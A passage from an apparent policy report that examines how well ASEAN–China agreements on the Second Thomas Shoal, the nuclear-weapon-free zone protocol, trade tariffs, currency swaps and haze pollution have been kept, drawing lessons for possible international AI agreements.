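Some of these differences may be smaller than they sound. Grossman thinks it plausible that Manila quietly tells Beijing about a coming mission. If China then raises no objection, Beijing can call this approval and Manila can call it courtesy. After a delivery in October 2026, *Philippines denies needing China's approval for resupply* (Fan and Shen, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, described a video in which the supply ship's crew answered Chinese questions item by item, down to the weight of the supplies. This is an inspection in one sense, but it is not the same as letting foreign officers on board.

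The dispute over cargo matters because the cargo determines how long the ship will last. Manila's own phrase, "daily necessities", does not obviously include steel and cement, but Grossman believed Chinese officials had been letting construction materials through.

### Fifteen quiet missions and a bad summer

The arrangement worked for two years. The Philippines completed 13 missions by 4 March 2026, about one every six weeks, and Philippine officials reported no dangerous encounters. By August the total was 15 (Venzon, 2026, *Philippines Says China Blocked Sea Mission, First Since 2024*), so the pace had slowed. The two governments had reaffirmed the deal in January 2025, at their tenth regular consultation on the South China Sea. Beltran, in *‘It’s a win’: Philippines, China uphold South China Sea deal*, quoted analysts who thought it committed both states to the status quo.

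The Second Thomas Shoal understanding began to weaken on 20 July 2026. Philippine officials said that Chinese coast guard crews had struck sailors with wooden batons near the Sierra Madre, injuring two. China said that the Philippines had started it and that rubber boats from the Sierra Madre had rammed a Chinese patrol boat, according to Interaksyon's *Philippines, China summon each other's envoys over South China Sea incident* (2026). Each government summoned the other's ambassador. China's ambassador, Jing Quan, also accused Manila of breaching the understanding by building on the ship. The Philippine National Maritime Council rejected this and said the understanding neither approves nor restricts what the Philippines does at the shoal (Unite, *NMC*, 2026).

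Using batons seriously breached the Declaration's promise not to use force, but it may not have breached the understanding, which Manila says covers resupply missions. The understanding clearly did cover the next incident, on 24 September, when Chinese coast guard and navy ships stopped a supply mission. It was the first publicly known obstruction since the deal. The Philippine coast guard said that dangerous manoeuvres had created a serious risk of collision, though nobody was hurt, according to AsiaOne's *Philippines accuses China of obstructing resupply mission in South China Sea* (2026).

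China's account blames the Philippines instead. Fan (2026), in *China Coast Guard thwarts Philippine illegal resupply attempt around Ren'ai Jiao*, quoted a Chinese researcher who said that Beijing had rejected the request in advance and that Manila had gone ahead anyway. The article put the interception about 60 nautical miles from the shoal. The Philippines broke the deal if China has a right to refuse missions, and China broke it if not. Outsiders can see what the ships did, but they can't tell who was in breach because the text of the deal hasn't been published.

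The arrangement recovered. On 21 October, less than four weeks later, the Philippines delivered supplies while the Chinese coast guard watched. Xinhua's *China Coast Guard monitors latest Philippine resupply activity at Ren'ai Jiao* (2026) attributed the delivery to China's approval, and the Philippine military again denied needing any. That brought the known total to at least 16 completed missions and one blocked. Relations were still poor. Two days before the delivery, Manila had summoned the Chinese ambassador over remarks it took as a threat of force, which he denied, according to AsiaOne's *China's coast guard monitors the Philippines resupplying vessel at disputed shoal* (2026). In early November the two foreign ministers agreed to keep communication open and avoid inflammatory rhetoric, as Oliquino (2026) reported in *Phl, China pledge calmer ties*. Within two weeks, at a conference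 in Manila, a Chinese academic defended the use of water cannon and the Philippine coast guard's spokesman rebutted him, according to Villamente's *Chinese summit delegate sidesteps maritime rift* (2026).

### Why the narrow deal held for so long

The June 2024 clash frightened both sides. Liu argues that it showed how quickly a scuffle could draw in the United States, Manila's treaty ally. This fear might have calmed the shoal without any agreement, so the understanding does not deserve all the credit for the missions that followed. But Chinese captains would not have known from fear alone which boats to let through. In May 2024, China had claimed that it had a "new model" for managing supply missions, approved by the Philippine chain of command. Manila denied this, as South China Morning Post's *Second Thomas Shoal war of words heats up* reported, and the violence got worse. Unlike the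 "new model", the July deal was one that both governments publicly acknowledged.

The deal also required little of either side. The Philippines could feed its troops, and China could watch the boats and so claim control. The Diplomat (2024) judged after an early mission that such a minimal understanding could respect both sides' red lines. Only two governments had to agree, so ASEAN's consensus rule did not apply.

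Repetition probably helped too. A supply boat arrives every month or two, and both coast guards film each delivery. Each side can quickly see whether the other has behaved as expected and respond on the next run, and neither gains much by wrecking an arrangement it will need again in six weeks. The recovery in October fits this explanation. An AI agreement seems less likely to have such a regular test unless the parties schedule one, such as a joint evaluation of new models at fixed intervals.

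Secrecy made the deal easier to reach but harder to defend. Each government could describe it to its own public in terms the other would never have signed. Jeffrey Ordaniel, who runs a Philippine maritime think tank, argued that the deal "rewards coercion" and that its secrecy risks undermining the tribunal's ruling. Inquirer's *Deal with China ensured 13 successful Ayungin missions* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Rogelio Villanueva Jr., a Philippine foreign ministry spokesman, denied that the deal encouraged coercion and defended the confidentiality as normal for national security matters. After the July clash, retired Supreme Court justice Antonio Carpio urged the government to disclose the understanding and end it, according to Lozada's *Explain China deal, Marcos gov't told* (2026). By October the Philippine coast guard was lukewarm, and its spokesman told Radyo Pilipinas that the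 deal's value was for the foreign ministry to assess (*Provisional understanding ng Pilipinas at China, nilinaw ng PCG*, 2026).

Ordaniel's criticism has some merit, since China, at least in its own view, gained a say over the missions after its crews used violence to stop them. But the alternative in July 2024 was probably more violence or an abandoned ship, and Manila has kept its garrison.

The deal also left China free to apply pressure elsewhere, because it covered only the supply of one ship. In August 2024, within a month of the first quiet delivery, Chinese and Philippine coast guard ships collided several times at nearby Sabina Shoal. The following year, the Chinese coast guard more than doubled its presence at Scarborough Shoal. Neither move broke the deal, and China may have planned both anyway.

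## The nuclear-weapon-free zone and the signatures of the nuclear powers

The agreements on ships and reefs are political promises, but Southeast Asian governments also wrote a binding treaty on nuclear weapons that lets them send inspectors to one another. The treaty has a separate protocol for the nuclear powers to sign. More than thirty years after the treaty opened, none of them has signed the protocol, though China has offered to be the first.

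### What the Southeast Asian states gave up

Ten states signed the Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone, or Bangkok Treaty, on 15 December 1995. Seven already belonged to ASEAN, and the other three (Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar) had joined by 1999. ASEAN's leaders had agreed in 1987 to work towards such a zone, but the Philippines then hosted large American bases and the United States opposed the idea. After the Cold War ended and the last of those bases closed in 1992, the governments took three more years to finish the text. The treaty came into force in March 1997.

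The parties promised not to develop, make, acquire, possess or test nuclear weapons. They also promised not to let any other state station, test or use them on their territory. They may run nuclear power stations if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, can check that the material stays in civilian use.

All ten states had already renounced nuclear weapons of their own by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement that limits nuclear arms to five recognised states. That treaty does not stop a state from hosting an ally's weapons, as Germany and Italy do. The Bangkok Treaty therefore mainly added a ban on stationing nuclear weapons.

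The treaty's enforcement rules are strict by ASEAN's standards. A party that suspects another can ask for an explanation, and then for a fact-finding mission of three IAEA inspectors, none of them from either country. A Commission of foreign ministers oversees the treaty and can decide by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus. The Commission has no secretariat, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2013), an American research institute, attributes to ASEAN's informal style.

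### How well they have kept it

No Southeast Asian state has acquired nuclear weapons or is known to host them. The Philippines agreed in 2014 to let American forces store equipment at its bases again, but the agreement excludes nuclear weapons.

The main scare came in 2010, when a defector from Myanmar's army produced photographs of equipment that he said was part of a secret nuclear programme. A former IAEA inspector who studied the photographs agreed, while other specialists thought the evidence weak. Myanmar denied the charge, and in 2013 it signed an agreement to give the IAEA wider access. The treaty gave every ASEAN government the right to ask for a fact-finding mission, but none is known to have done so. They evidently found it easier to consult a neighbour quietly than to send inspectors.

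The treaty probably changed its members' conduct only a little. None of them had a serious weapons programme to abandon in 1995, and the Philippines had written a policy against nuclear weapons into its constitution in 1987. But the ban on stationing nuclear weapons gives a small state a legal reason to refuse a powerful ally, and it reassures neighbours that the ally has not brought any in. The ASEAN states reached this agreement in eight years, without China or any other outside power, and their governments wanted much the same thing.

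### What the protocol asks of the nuclear powers

The protocol to the Bangkok Treaty is open to the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. They would promise to respect the Bangkok Treaty, not to help anyone violate it, and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its parties. They would also promise not to use or threaten to use them anywhere within the zone, according to the United Nations' *Protocols to the Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone Treaties*.

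This last promise causes trouble because the zone is so large. It covers the parties' continental shelves and 200-mile exclusive economic zones, whereas the African zone ends with the territorial sea, twelve miles out, and the Central Asian zone has no ocean coast.

On a literal reading, the protocol would bar an American submarine 150 nautical miles off the Philippines from firing a nuclear weapon at China or Russia, even though the law of the sea gives it the same freedom to sail there as on the high seas. The launch would break the protocol because it used a nuclear weapon within the zone, even if the nuclear war had begun elsewhere and the launch harmed no Southeast Asian state. The African and Central Asian protocols protect the members from attack but do not restrict launches at third countries.

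The treaty is also unclear about ships in transit. It preserves rights of passage under the law of the sea and lets each party decide whether to admit foreign warships to its ports. But it forbids stationing nuclear weapons and sets no limit on how long a ship carrying them can stay before they count as stationed. The United States refuses to confirm or deny which of its ships carry nuclear weapons, so it could not easily take part in a dispute about a particular ship. The nuclear powers also wanted the right to present their case to the treaty's executive bodies, a demand that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies lists among the disputed points.

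China had a different worry about geography, which was that signing might seem to accept its neighbours' maritime boundaries. It claims much of the sea that they count as their exclusive economic zones. The Nation's *Nuclear states shun ASEAN treaty* (2012) reported that China had raised the issues of its sovereignty and its own economic zone with ASEAN. The two sides prepared a separate memorandum of understanding, apparently to settle this concern.

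### The signing that ASEAN called off

Talks between ASEAN and the five powers began in May 2001, according to Chaturvedi's 2012 analysis, *Southeast Asian Nuclear Weapons Free Zone Treaty*. They lapsed for years and resumed in 2011. That November the governments announced that they had finished negotiating, and in January 2012 Cambodia, the new ASEAN Chair, wrote to the five powers urging them to sign. The five powers agreed to sign in Phnom Penh on 12 July.

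The treaty's Commission postponed the ceremony four days before it was due. A Cambodian official told Xinhua that France, Russia, Britain and the United States had submitted reservations "very late", leaving the Commission no time to review them. A state uses a reservation to exclude or change the effect of part of a treaty it is joining. Press reports at the time said that France wanted to preserve its right of self-defence, Britain wanted to allow for new threats, and Russia was concerned about the passage of ships and aircraft.

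Accounts differ on the American position. The United Nations says only that France, Russia and Britain had reservations. Davenport, in *SE Asian Nuclear Protocol Falters*, wrote that "at least three" countries did. Chaturvedi reported that all the powers except China had asked for more time, so Washington may have wanted a delay without having reservations.

ASEAN hoped to hold the ceremony that November instead, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *ASEAN eyes November for anti-nuke treaty as P5 hesitates* (2012), but the powers did not sign. ASEAN shares responsibility for the long delay that followed. Nuclear powers have often attached statements of this kind to the protocols of other zones, whose members accepted the signatures anyway, but ASEAN has held out for signatures with no reservations.

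The objection to Britain's reservation is fair, because if Britain could set its promise aside whenever it saw a new threat, it alone would decide when the promise applied. Southeast Asian states would have gained little more than a statement of current British policy. But qualified promises from all five nuclear-weapon states might still have been worth more than having none, as has been the case since 2012.

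### Where the five powers stand

The five nuclear powers have said they are willing to sign, but none has. In the autumn of 2016 they jointly reaffirmed their readiness to sign "at the soonest possible time", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). NTI's *Southeast Asian Nuclear Weapon Free Zone (SEANWFZ) Treaty (Bangkok Treaty)* records ASEAN summits in 2022 and 2023 at which leaders restated their support for the zone or called for more talks.

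The subject came up again in July 2025, when Malaysia was Chair. Its foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, said that China and Russia had indicated they were ready and that the United States was still reviewing the treaty. *China Willing To Sign SEANWFZ Treaty Without Reservation* (Nor Afandi, 2025) reports that he said a few days later that China would sign without reservation, and that two or three other nuclear states, which he did not name, had asked to resume talks. *China ready to sign nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty* (Report, 2025) quotes a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry confirming its willingness to "take the lead".

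Russia's readiness is less certain. Moscow had not commented publicly when DW covered the minister's remarks, and in a 2025 paper to the United Nations, ASEAN still counted Russia among the states whose reservations were holding up the protocol. Russia may have been ready to sign on its own terms, as it was in 2012.

| Power | In July 2012 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| China | Ready to sign, alongside a memorandum with ASEAN | Ready to sign without reservations |
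| Russia | Reservation, reportedly on passage | Ready, according to Malaysia; ASEAN lists its reservation as unresolved |
| United States | Asked for more time; accounts differ on a reservation | Reviewing the treaty in July 2025 |
| Britain | Reservation, reportedly on new threats | Reservation unresolved |
| France | Reservation, reportedly on self-defence | Reservation unresolved |

China has not signed either. In July 2025 it was waiting for the documents to be ready, according to The Financial Express' *Malaysia says China ready to sign SEA nuclear weapons-free treaty* (2025). ASEAN and China's plan of action for 2026 to 2030 commits them only to "discussing the signing". In May 2026 ASEAN's leaders said they would welcome any nuclear power willing to sign and ratify without reservations and to give formal written assurance of this beforehand. This demand for written assurance looks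 like a precaution against another surprise in the last week before a signing.

Two months later, the ASEAN states no longer expressed a common view of China's offer. The chair's statement of their July meetings presents most of its section on China as the view of the whole meeting, but it says that only "some ASEAN Member States" welcomed China's willingness to sign (ASEAN, 2026). The statement does not explain the narrower wording. Some members may prefer all five powers to sign together, so that Beijing cannot use the zone to score points against Washington. Members with claims in the South China Sea may also want to see what a Chinese signature would mean for their waters.

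Because ASEAN decides by consensus, these members can delay accepting China's offer to sign, and no signature has been reported since. The obstacle to a Chinese signature in 2026 therefore seems to lie at least partly within ASEAN.

Signing would not be enough, since the protocol binds a state only after that state ratifies it. China has ratified the corresponding protocols of the Latin American, South Pacific, African and Central Asian zones. The United States has ratified only the Latin American one. On the Central Asian treaty's twentieth anniversary, Hall (2026) noted in *20 years old* that the United States had still not ratified the protocol it signed in 2014.

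### Why China would go first

China gives up very little with this offer. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and not to use or threaten to use them against any state without them. A commentary in Global Security Review connects the offer to this policy. Most of the protocol would turn an existing Chinese promise into a legal obligation, and China has no plausible reason to attack Southeast Asia with nuclear weapons when it has many other ways to put pressure on its neighbours.

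The offer also earns China lasting credit. In July 2026 ASEAN was still thanking China for being the first of its partners to join the Treaty of Amity and Cooperation, 23 years earlier. China could expect similar thanks for being first to sign the protocol, and it has already received some for repeating the offer for years while others held up the signing.

The evidence is also consistent with China wanting to put pressure on its rivals, though nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much this motive matters. The protocol would restrict the United States more than China, because American submarines cross the region between the Pacific and Indian Oceans, the Philippines and Thailand are American treaty allies, and the United States keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first. If China signed and the United States did not, American diplomats would have to explain the difference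 at every ASEAN meeting, which would benefit China.

Together, these motives would explain the offer even if China had no wish to limit itself. They do not make the offer insincere, because a government can believe in a nuclear-free neighbourhood and also enjoy its rivals' embarrassment.

### What a signature would show

The protocol would restrict China's own forces in one respect, because a Chinese submarine that launched its missiles from Vietnam's exclusive economic zone would break it just as an American one would. China keeps its ballistic-missile submarines at Hainan, on the northern edge of the South China Sea, and American defence officials believe that they patrol in that sea. They are meant to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so China's promise never to strike first does not restrain them.

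China could get around this by keeping its submarines in waters that no party to the treaty claims, or by saying that the waters are Chinese, an argument that the memorandum with ASEAN might protect. Mischief Reef is the hardest case, because Manila would count it as part of the nuclear-free zone and China treats its air base there as Chinese territory. If the memorandum leaves the question open, a nuclear-armed bomber could use the base and the two governments would disagree about whether the protocol covered it. China can therefore offer to sign "without reservations" and still obtain something close to a reservation in a side document.

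Even if the nuclear powers signed the protocol, nobody could check their compliance. The treaty's inspectors can visit the Southeast Asian parties, but the protocol gives them no access to the nuclear powers' forces, and missile submarines stay hidden on patrol. A forbidden launch would be discovered only during a nuclear war.

A Chinese signature would still have some value. Beijing can revise its no-first-use policy whenever it likes, and Chinese strategists have sometimes debated whether the policy is wise. A ratified protocol would be harder to abandon, and it would give Southeast Asian governments grounds for a legal complaint if a future Chinese leadership threatened them with nuclear weapons.

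However, China's signature would be weak evidence that it will accept limits on its own forces. The signature would cover how China might use nuclear weapons in a place where it does not expect to need them, but not how many it builds. In 2024 China broke off its arms-control consultations with the United States while its arsenal was growing quickly. The signature would therefore be a poor basis for predicting whether China would accept limits on military AI, which it does expect to use. The terms of the memorandum would be more informative. If China agreed that the protocol applies in the disputed waters without prejudice to anyone's claim, it would be accepting a restriction in the one part of the zone where its forces operate every day.

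## Binding agreements on trade, currency and haze

On 4 November 2002, ASEAN's members and China signed both the non-binding Declaration on the South China Sea and a binding framework for a free trade area in Phnom Penh. They have kept the trade promises far better, but the two agreements also cover different subjects, so this comparison alone does not establish that legal force made the difference. Two other binding agreements help separate the effect of legal force from that of subject. No government has ever drawn on the region's currency-swap arrangement, and Indonesia has repeatedly failed to prevent the fires covered by ASEAN's haze treaty.

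### From a framework to a free trade area

Chinese Premier Zhu Rongji raised the idea of a free trade area in November 2000. China was about to join the World Trade Organization, and Southeast Asian governments feared that China would take their export markets and foreign investment. A year later, ASEAN and Chinese leaders agreed to create the area within ten years.

The 2002 framework set the deadlines before negotiators had worked out the details. China and ASEAN's six older members would remove tariffs on most goods by 2010, and Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam would follow by 2015. China also agreed to an "early harvest", under which tariffs on fruit, vegetables, fish and other farm products began to fall in January 2004, before the parties had settled the rest. This gave some Southeast Asian exporters an early reason to support the deal, though garlic growers in northern Thailand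 lost sales to cheaper Chinese garlic.

ASEAN and China signed the Agreement on Trade in Goods on 29 November 2004, with a timetable for cutting each band of tariffs. China and the six older ASEAN members had to cap tariffs of 20 percent or more at 20 percent in 2005, 12 percent in 2007, 5 percent in 2009 and zero in 2010. Each could cut tariffs later and less deeply on up to 400 product categories that it listed as sensitive, if these made up no more than a tenth of its imports from the other side. Indonesia used this exception to keep protecting rice.

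On the same day, they signed an agreement on settling disputes. A government that believes another has broken the rules first asks for consultations. If these do not settle the dispute within 60 days, it can demand a panel of three arbitrators, and the head of the WTO appoints the chair if the two sides cannot agree on one. The panel's ruling is final, and if the loser ignores it, the winner may withdraw trade benefits it had granted the loser. No government is publicly known to have used this procedure.

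By January 2010 the six older members had cut their average tariff on Chinese goods from 12.8 to 0.6 percent, and China had cut its average tariff on theirs from 9.8 to 0.1 percent. Agreements on services and investment followed the one on goods, and the parties signed a first upgrade in 2015.

The second upgrade, known as 3.0, took effect on 1 December 2026. According to Xinhua's *How an upgraded China-ASEAN free trade agreement will deepen regional integration* (2026), negotiations lasted from November 2022 to May 2025, and the parties signed that October. At the Manila summit two weeks before the upgrade took effect, the leaders announced its start date but could only express hope for an early conclusion to the Code of Conduct talks.

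| Period | Free trade | Conduct in the South China Sea |
|---|---|---|
| November 2002 | Leaders sign the framework | Governments sign the Declaration |
| 2004–2005 | Governments sign the goods and dispute agreements; tariff cuts begin | Officials start on guidelines for the Declaration |
| 2010–2011 | Tariffs on most goods reach zero | Officials adopt the guidelines |
| 2013–2015 | Governments negotiate and sign the first upgrade | Code consultations begin; China builds its artificial islands |
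| 2018–2019 | The first upgrade takes full effect | Officials agree on a single draft and finish a first reading |
| 2022–2025 | Governments negotiate and sign the 3.0 upgrade | Officials finish a second reading and reach a third |
| Late 2026 | The 3.0 upgrade takes effect | The parties miss their deadline |

The 3.0 upgrade moved quickly partly because its content is modest. Unlike the earlier versions, it offers no new market access, as a Chinese commerce official told Xinhua. It sets up cooperation in nine areas, including the digital economy, customs procedures and technical standards.

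ASEAN's *ACFTA 3.0 Upgrade Protocol* (2025) takes effect 60 days after China and at least five ASEAN members have completed their domestic procedures. Each remaining signatory joins when it is ready, so a delay in one country cannot hold up the rest. Ten ASEAN members signed, all except Timor-Leste, which had joined ASEAN two days earlier.

### Why governments cut their tariffs on time

The tariff cuts were real changes in behaviour. China was already lowering its tariffs to join the WTO, but the WTO did not require it to cut them almost to zero for Southeast Asian exporters. Indonesia offers better evidence that the agreement made governments do what they otherwise would not have done. Its manufacturers feared Chinese competition, and shortly before the 2010 deadline its government asked to renegotiate the cuts on 228 product categories. China agreed to discuss the balance of trade, and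 Indonesia still made the cuts.

Trade between ASEAN and China passed $1 trillion in 2025, 18 times its level in 2002. The free trade area can explain only part of this growth, since China's trade with the whole world grew about tenfold over the same period. ASEAN's economies also became suppliers to Chinese factories, and this might have happened even with higher tariffs.

Both sides expected to gain from lower tariffs, whereas claimants to a reef can gain control only at each other's expense. But mutual gain does not ensure compliance, and Downs and colleagues used tariffs as their example of a promise that each side is tempted to break while the other keeps it. The timetable reduced this temptation by dividing a large concession into small ones. In 2007 each government could check whether its partners had cut their tariffs to 12 percent before cutting its own to 5 percent. The list of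 sensitive products let governments shield the most politically influential industries, so they had less reason to break the rules on the others.

Thousands of firms check that customs officers follow the tariff agreement, because mistakes cost them money, so no inspectors are needed to detect breaches. Suppose a Malaysian company ships furniture worth 100,000 dollars to Guangzhou in 2012, when the agreed tariff is zero, and a customs officer charges 10 percent. The importer receives a bill for 10,000 dollars and can compare it with the published schedule the same day. The Malaysian company then complains to its trade ministry, which has a clear case to take to Beijing.

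The officials who promised tariff cuts could also carry them out. Commerce ministries negotiated the tariff schedules, and customs services that answer to central governments collect the duties. China's foreign ministry has never had that kind of control over the coast guard. A binding Code of Conduct would not solve this problem unless the agencies that run the ships accepted it too.

### The banana dispute of 2012

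Governments can keep every tariff promise and still use trade to punish a partner. In April 2012 Chinese and Philippine ships began a standoff at Scarborough Shoal that ended with China in control. Within weeks Chinese inspectors tightened their checks on Philippine bananas, citing insect pests, and containers of fruit rotted in Chinese ports. Chinese travel agencies also suspended tours to the Philippines. China lifted restrictions on 27 Philippine fruit exporters in October 2016, when the new president, Rodrigo Duterte, visited Beijing and set aside the South China Sea tribunal's ruling.

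Many Filipinos saw the curbs as retaliation, and the timing of their removal supports this view. The timing of their start is less clear evidence, since Chinese inspectors had reported pests in March, before the standoff. Angela Poh, a researcher in Singapore, argued in *The Myth of Chinese Sanctions over South China Sea Disputes* (2017) that the evidence for a deliberate sanction was weak.

This ambiguity is part of why such pressure is useful. Trade rules let any government stop diseased fruit, so the Philippines would have had to prove that the insects were a pretext. It did not take China to arbitration under the 2004 agreement. The importers knew that their bananas were stuck, but they could not show that anyone had broken a rule. The 3.0 upgrade would probably not have helped. According to Xinhua's *What benefits will China-ASEAN FTA 3.0 bring to ASEAN and beyond* (2026), customs officers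 should release perishable goods in under six hours "where practicable", once the goods meet the requirements. That would not cover a shipment that has failed a pest inspection.

The episode also shows a risk of successful trade agreements, which is that the more a country sells to China, the more it can lose in a dispute over something else. If Southeast Asian hospitals and ministries come to depend on Chinese AI services, a slow software update or a sudden security review could put the same kind of pressure on them, and the cause would be just as hard to prove.

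### A currency promise that nobody has used

ASEAN's members, China, Japan and South Korea set up the Chiang Mai Initiative in May 2000, after the Asian financial crisis of 1997 had drained several countries of the dollars they needed to pay foreign debts. It began as a network of deals between pairs of central banks. In March 2010 the governments replaced those deals with a single binding contract, now worth 240 billion dollars.

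A member in financial trouble exchanges its own currency for dollars and reverses the exchange later. Thailand, for example, can request almost 23 billion dollars. The group can approve 40 percent of that, about 9 billion, on its own, but the rest requires a programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members approve loans by a two-thirds majority of weighted votes. China and Japan each hold a little over 28 percent of the votes, so neither can block a loan alone. China has therefore accepted majority voting alongside ASEAN in a binding agreement on loans, which it has refused to do on security.

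No member has ever drawn on the arrangement. In the 2008 financial crisis, when only the earlier network existed, South Korea and Singapore each obtained a $30 billion swap line from the US Federal Reserve, and Indonesia arranged standby loans from Japan, Australia and the development banks. Governments in the region had also built up large reserves to avoid having to ask for help, and after 1997 many of them regarded an IMF programme as a humiliation.

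Nobody knows whether the members would keep this promise. Each central bank holds its own contribution until a partner asks for it, so there is no shared fund. The contract lets members decline to pay in exceptional circumstances, which might be common in a regional crisis. The arrangement may have reassured investors, but other causes can also explain why they stayed calm. Members hold regular test runs with AMRO, a monitoring office in Singapore, in which officials practise a request and a transfer. A promise to help a neighbour during a serious AI incident would probably also go unused for years, and drills would be the main way to find out whether anyone could honour it.

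### The haze treaty

In 1997 and 1998, fires on plantations and drained peatland in Indonesia spread smoke over much of Southeast Asia. ASEAN's members responded by signing the Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution in Kuala Lumpur in June 2002, five months before the Phnom Penh summit. The binding treaty requires its parties to monitor and prevent fires, develop laws against them, and respond promptly when an affected neighbour asks for information.

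The haze treaty took effect in November 2003, after six countries had ratified it. Indonesia, the source of most of the smoke, was not one of them, so the treaty did not bind it. Singapore had its worst air pollution on record in June 2013. Indonesia's parliament approved the treaty in September 2014, twelve years after the signing, making Indonesia the last of ASEAN's ten members to ratify.

The next year brought some of the worst fires since 1997. They burned about 2.6 million hectares, and the World Bank put Indonesia's losses at 16 billion dollars. Researchers at Harvard and Columbia estimated that the smoke caused about 100,000 early deaths in Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore. An exceptionally strong El Niño had dried out the region, so a treaty Indonesia had joined only a year earlier could hardly have prevented all the damage. The 2019 fires were a fairer test of the treaty, because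 Indonesia had by then been a party for almost five years. About 1.6 million hectares burned that year. ASEAN also missed its target of a haze-free region by 2020.

Indonesia did act between the two disasters, setting up an agency to restore peatland in 2016 and restricting new clearing on peat. Fewer fires burned in the next two years, but those years were wetter. The government also had its own reasons to act, since Indonesians had breathed the worst of the smoke, and nobody has shown how much the treaty contributed.

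Satellites detect the fires, a weather centre in Singapore publishes daily counts, and people hundreds of kilometres away can smell the smoke, so a failure to detect fires does not explain this record. Outsiders often cannot tell who lit a particular fire, and Indonesia declined to share the maps that would show which company held the land. The treaty has no penalties or arbitrators and leaves disputes to consultation and negotiation. A neighbour may offer firefighters, but they cannot enter without Indonesia's consent.

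The government in Jakarta also had limited power over those who lit the fires. Burning is the cheapest way to clear land, local officials issue many of the permits, and the landholders range from large companies to families with a few hectares. In 2014 Singapore passed its own law, which lets it fine companies for fires abroad that pollute its air. Indonesia objected, and Singapore has struggled to get evidence from across the border.

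In the AI case, a government might ratify a safety treaty and then be unable to control its own companies. A binding text would give its neighbours a stronger argument, as the haze treaty did for Singapore and Malaysia, but it would not add staff to the regulator or reduce companies' incentive to skip tests.

### How much of its own programme ASEAN carries out

A group of former leaders and ministers who advised ASEAN on its Charter concluded in 2006 that ASEAN had enough ideas and plans, and that its real problem was getting members to comply. Commentators often say that ASEAN carries out only about 30 percent of its agreements, but the figure deserves little weight because they usually cite it without listing the agreements or explaining how they were counted.

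The scorecard for the ASEAN Economic Community, a programme to create a single market by the end of 2015, provides the best-documented figures. The Secretariat reported that members had carried out 469 of 506 high-priority measures by October 2015, or 92.7 percent. The full programme had 611 measures, of which members had completed 486, or 79.5 percent, so leaving out 105 measures raised the score by 13 points. Members moved more slowly on the later plan for 2025, finishing about 54 percent of its planned actions by the halfway point.

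These numbers probably overstate ASEAN's compliance, because governments reported on themselves and could count a measure as complete once they had passed a law, even if businesses noticed no difference. The numbers also cover economic promises, which members are more inclined to keep than promises about security or the environment.

The record on tariffs is stronger and easier to check. Members have removed almost 99 percent of the tariffs on one another's goods. But other trade rules multiplied while tariffs were falling. The Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia, a research body in Jakarta, counted 1,634 of these rules in the region in 2000 and 5,975 in 2015. Many protect health or safety and break no promise, though some also keep out competitors. Governments did most on tariffs, where a firm could check the result on an invoice.

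### AI in the two new economic agreements

Article 9.18 of the 3.0 upgrade may be the first binding clause on AI between ASEAN and China. Enterprise Singapore, a government agency, reproduces the chapter in *Digital Economy*. Under the article, each party "shall cooperate" to gain the benefits of AI and reduce its risks by encouraging knowledge exchange, safe and ethical use, innovation and cooperation on governance principles. The parties "shall endeavour to" work together on frameworks for trustworthy AI and to consider internationally recognised principles when they write their own.

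These are legal duties, but a government could meet them by attending a few meetings. The article contains no duty to test a model, report an accident or limit what anyone builds. It also defers to each party's own laws and policies. The customs chapter in the same upgrade is much more exact. It gives parties 30 days to name a contact point and 30 days to begin consultations after a request.

The 2004 arbitration procedure covers most of the digital chapter, including the AI article, for China and seven of the ASEAN members. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar are exempt for now. The parties postponed arbitration for five years on four articles, including those on moving data across borders and on forcing companies to keep their servers in the country. Governments delayed arbitration on commitments that could constrain them, but not on the AI article, presumably because it is hard to imagine anyone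 winning a case under it.

Suppose a Chinese company sells a medical chatbot in Thailand that gives dangerous advice, and Thai regulators want to see how the company tested it. Under the chapter, they can ask China about its laws and regulations, and China must answer promptly. But they have no right to the test results, and China may withhold confidential information whose disclosure would harm a company's legitimate commercial interests. The chapter also excludes government purchasing and information held for governments. Any party may take whatever action it considers necessary for its essential security, so the chapter does not constrain military AI.

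The chapter's oversight bodies and future talks may matter more than its AI article. A committee will oversee the chapter, and each party has to name a contact point. China's commerce ministry plans a sub-committee on the digital economy, according to Global Times' *China-ASEAN FTA 3.0 to take effect* (2026). Unless they agree otherwise, the parties must open talks within two years on several unsettled subjects, including source code, and they can agree to add others, such as AI testing. But the talks could also make testing harder. Many trade agreements forbid governments to demand a company's source code as a condition of selling its software. If ASEAN and China adopt such a rule without an exception for safety regulators, they will have a strong binding obligation that hinders inspection.

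ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement is a treaty among the eleven members and does not include China. Ministers signed it in Manila on 14 November 2026 after talks that began in September 2023. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, describes it as legally binding, with common rules on subjects including data flows, payments, cybersecurity and AI. It takes effect 180 days after the signing, which would be 13 May 2027. A Philippine trade official had told BusinessWorld that her country would need to ratify it first. Members that are ready can start particular projects and let others join later, much as the "ASEAN Minus X" formula allows.

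DEFA may not set rules for AI. The mandate in ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023) put AI under "Cooperation on Emerging Topics", which aimed for regulators to work together and keep up with new technology. When officials finished the text, ASEAN (2026) listed AI among the emerging technologies the agreement covers. Kao (2026), in *Remarks by H.E. Dr. Kao Kim Hourn, Secretary-General of ASEAN*, also spoke of cooperation on AI, which he said would prepare the way for regulatory frameworks. The articles themselves were still not public the day after the signing, according to a report on a Taiwanese news site, 索引新聞's *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026). Officials' statements about the agreement all point to a duty to cooperate, like the one in the 3.0 upgrade, and none mentions testing models or reporting incidents.

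## Sharing warnings about SARS and the Mekong River

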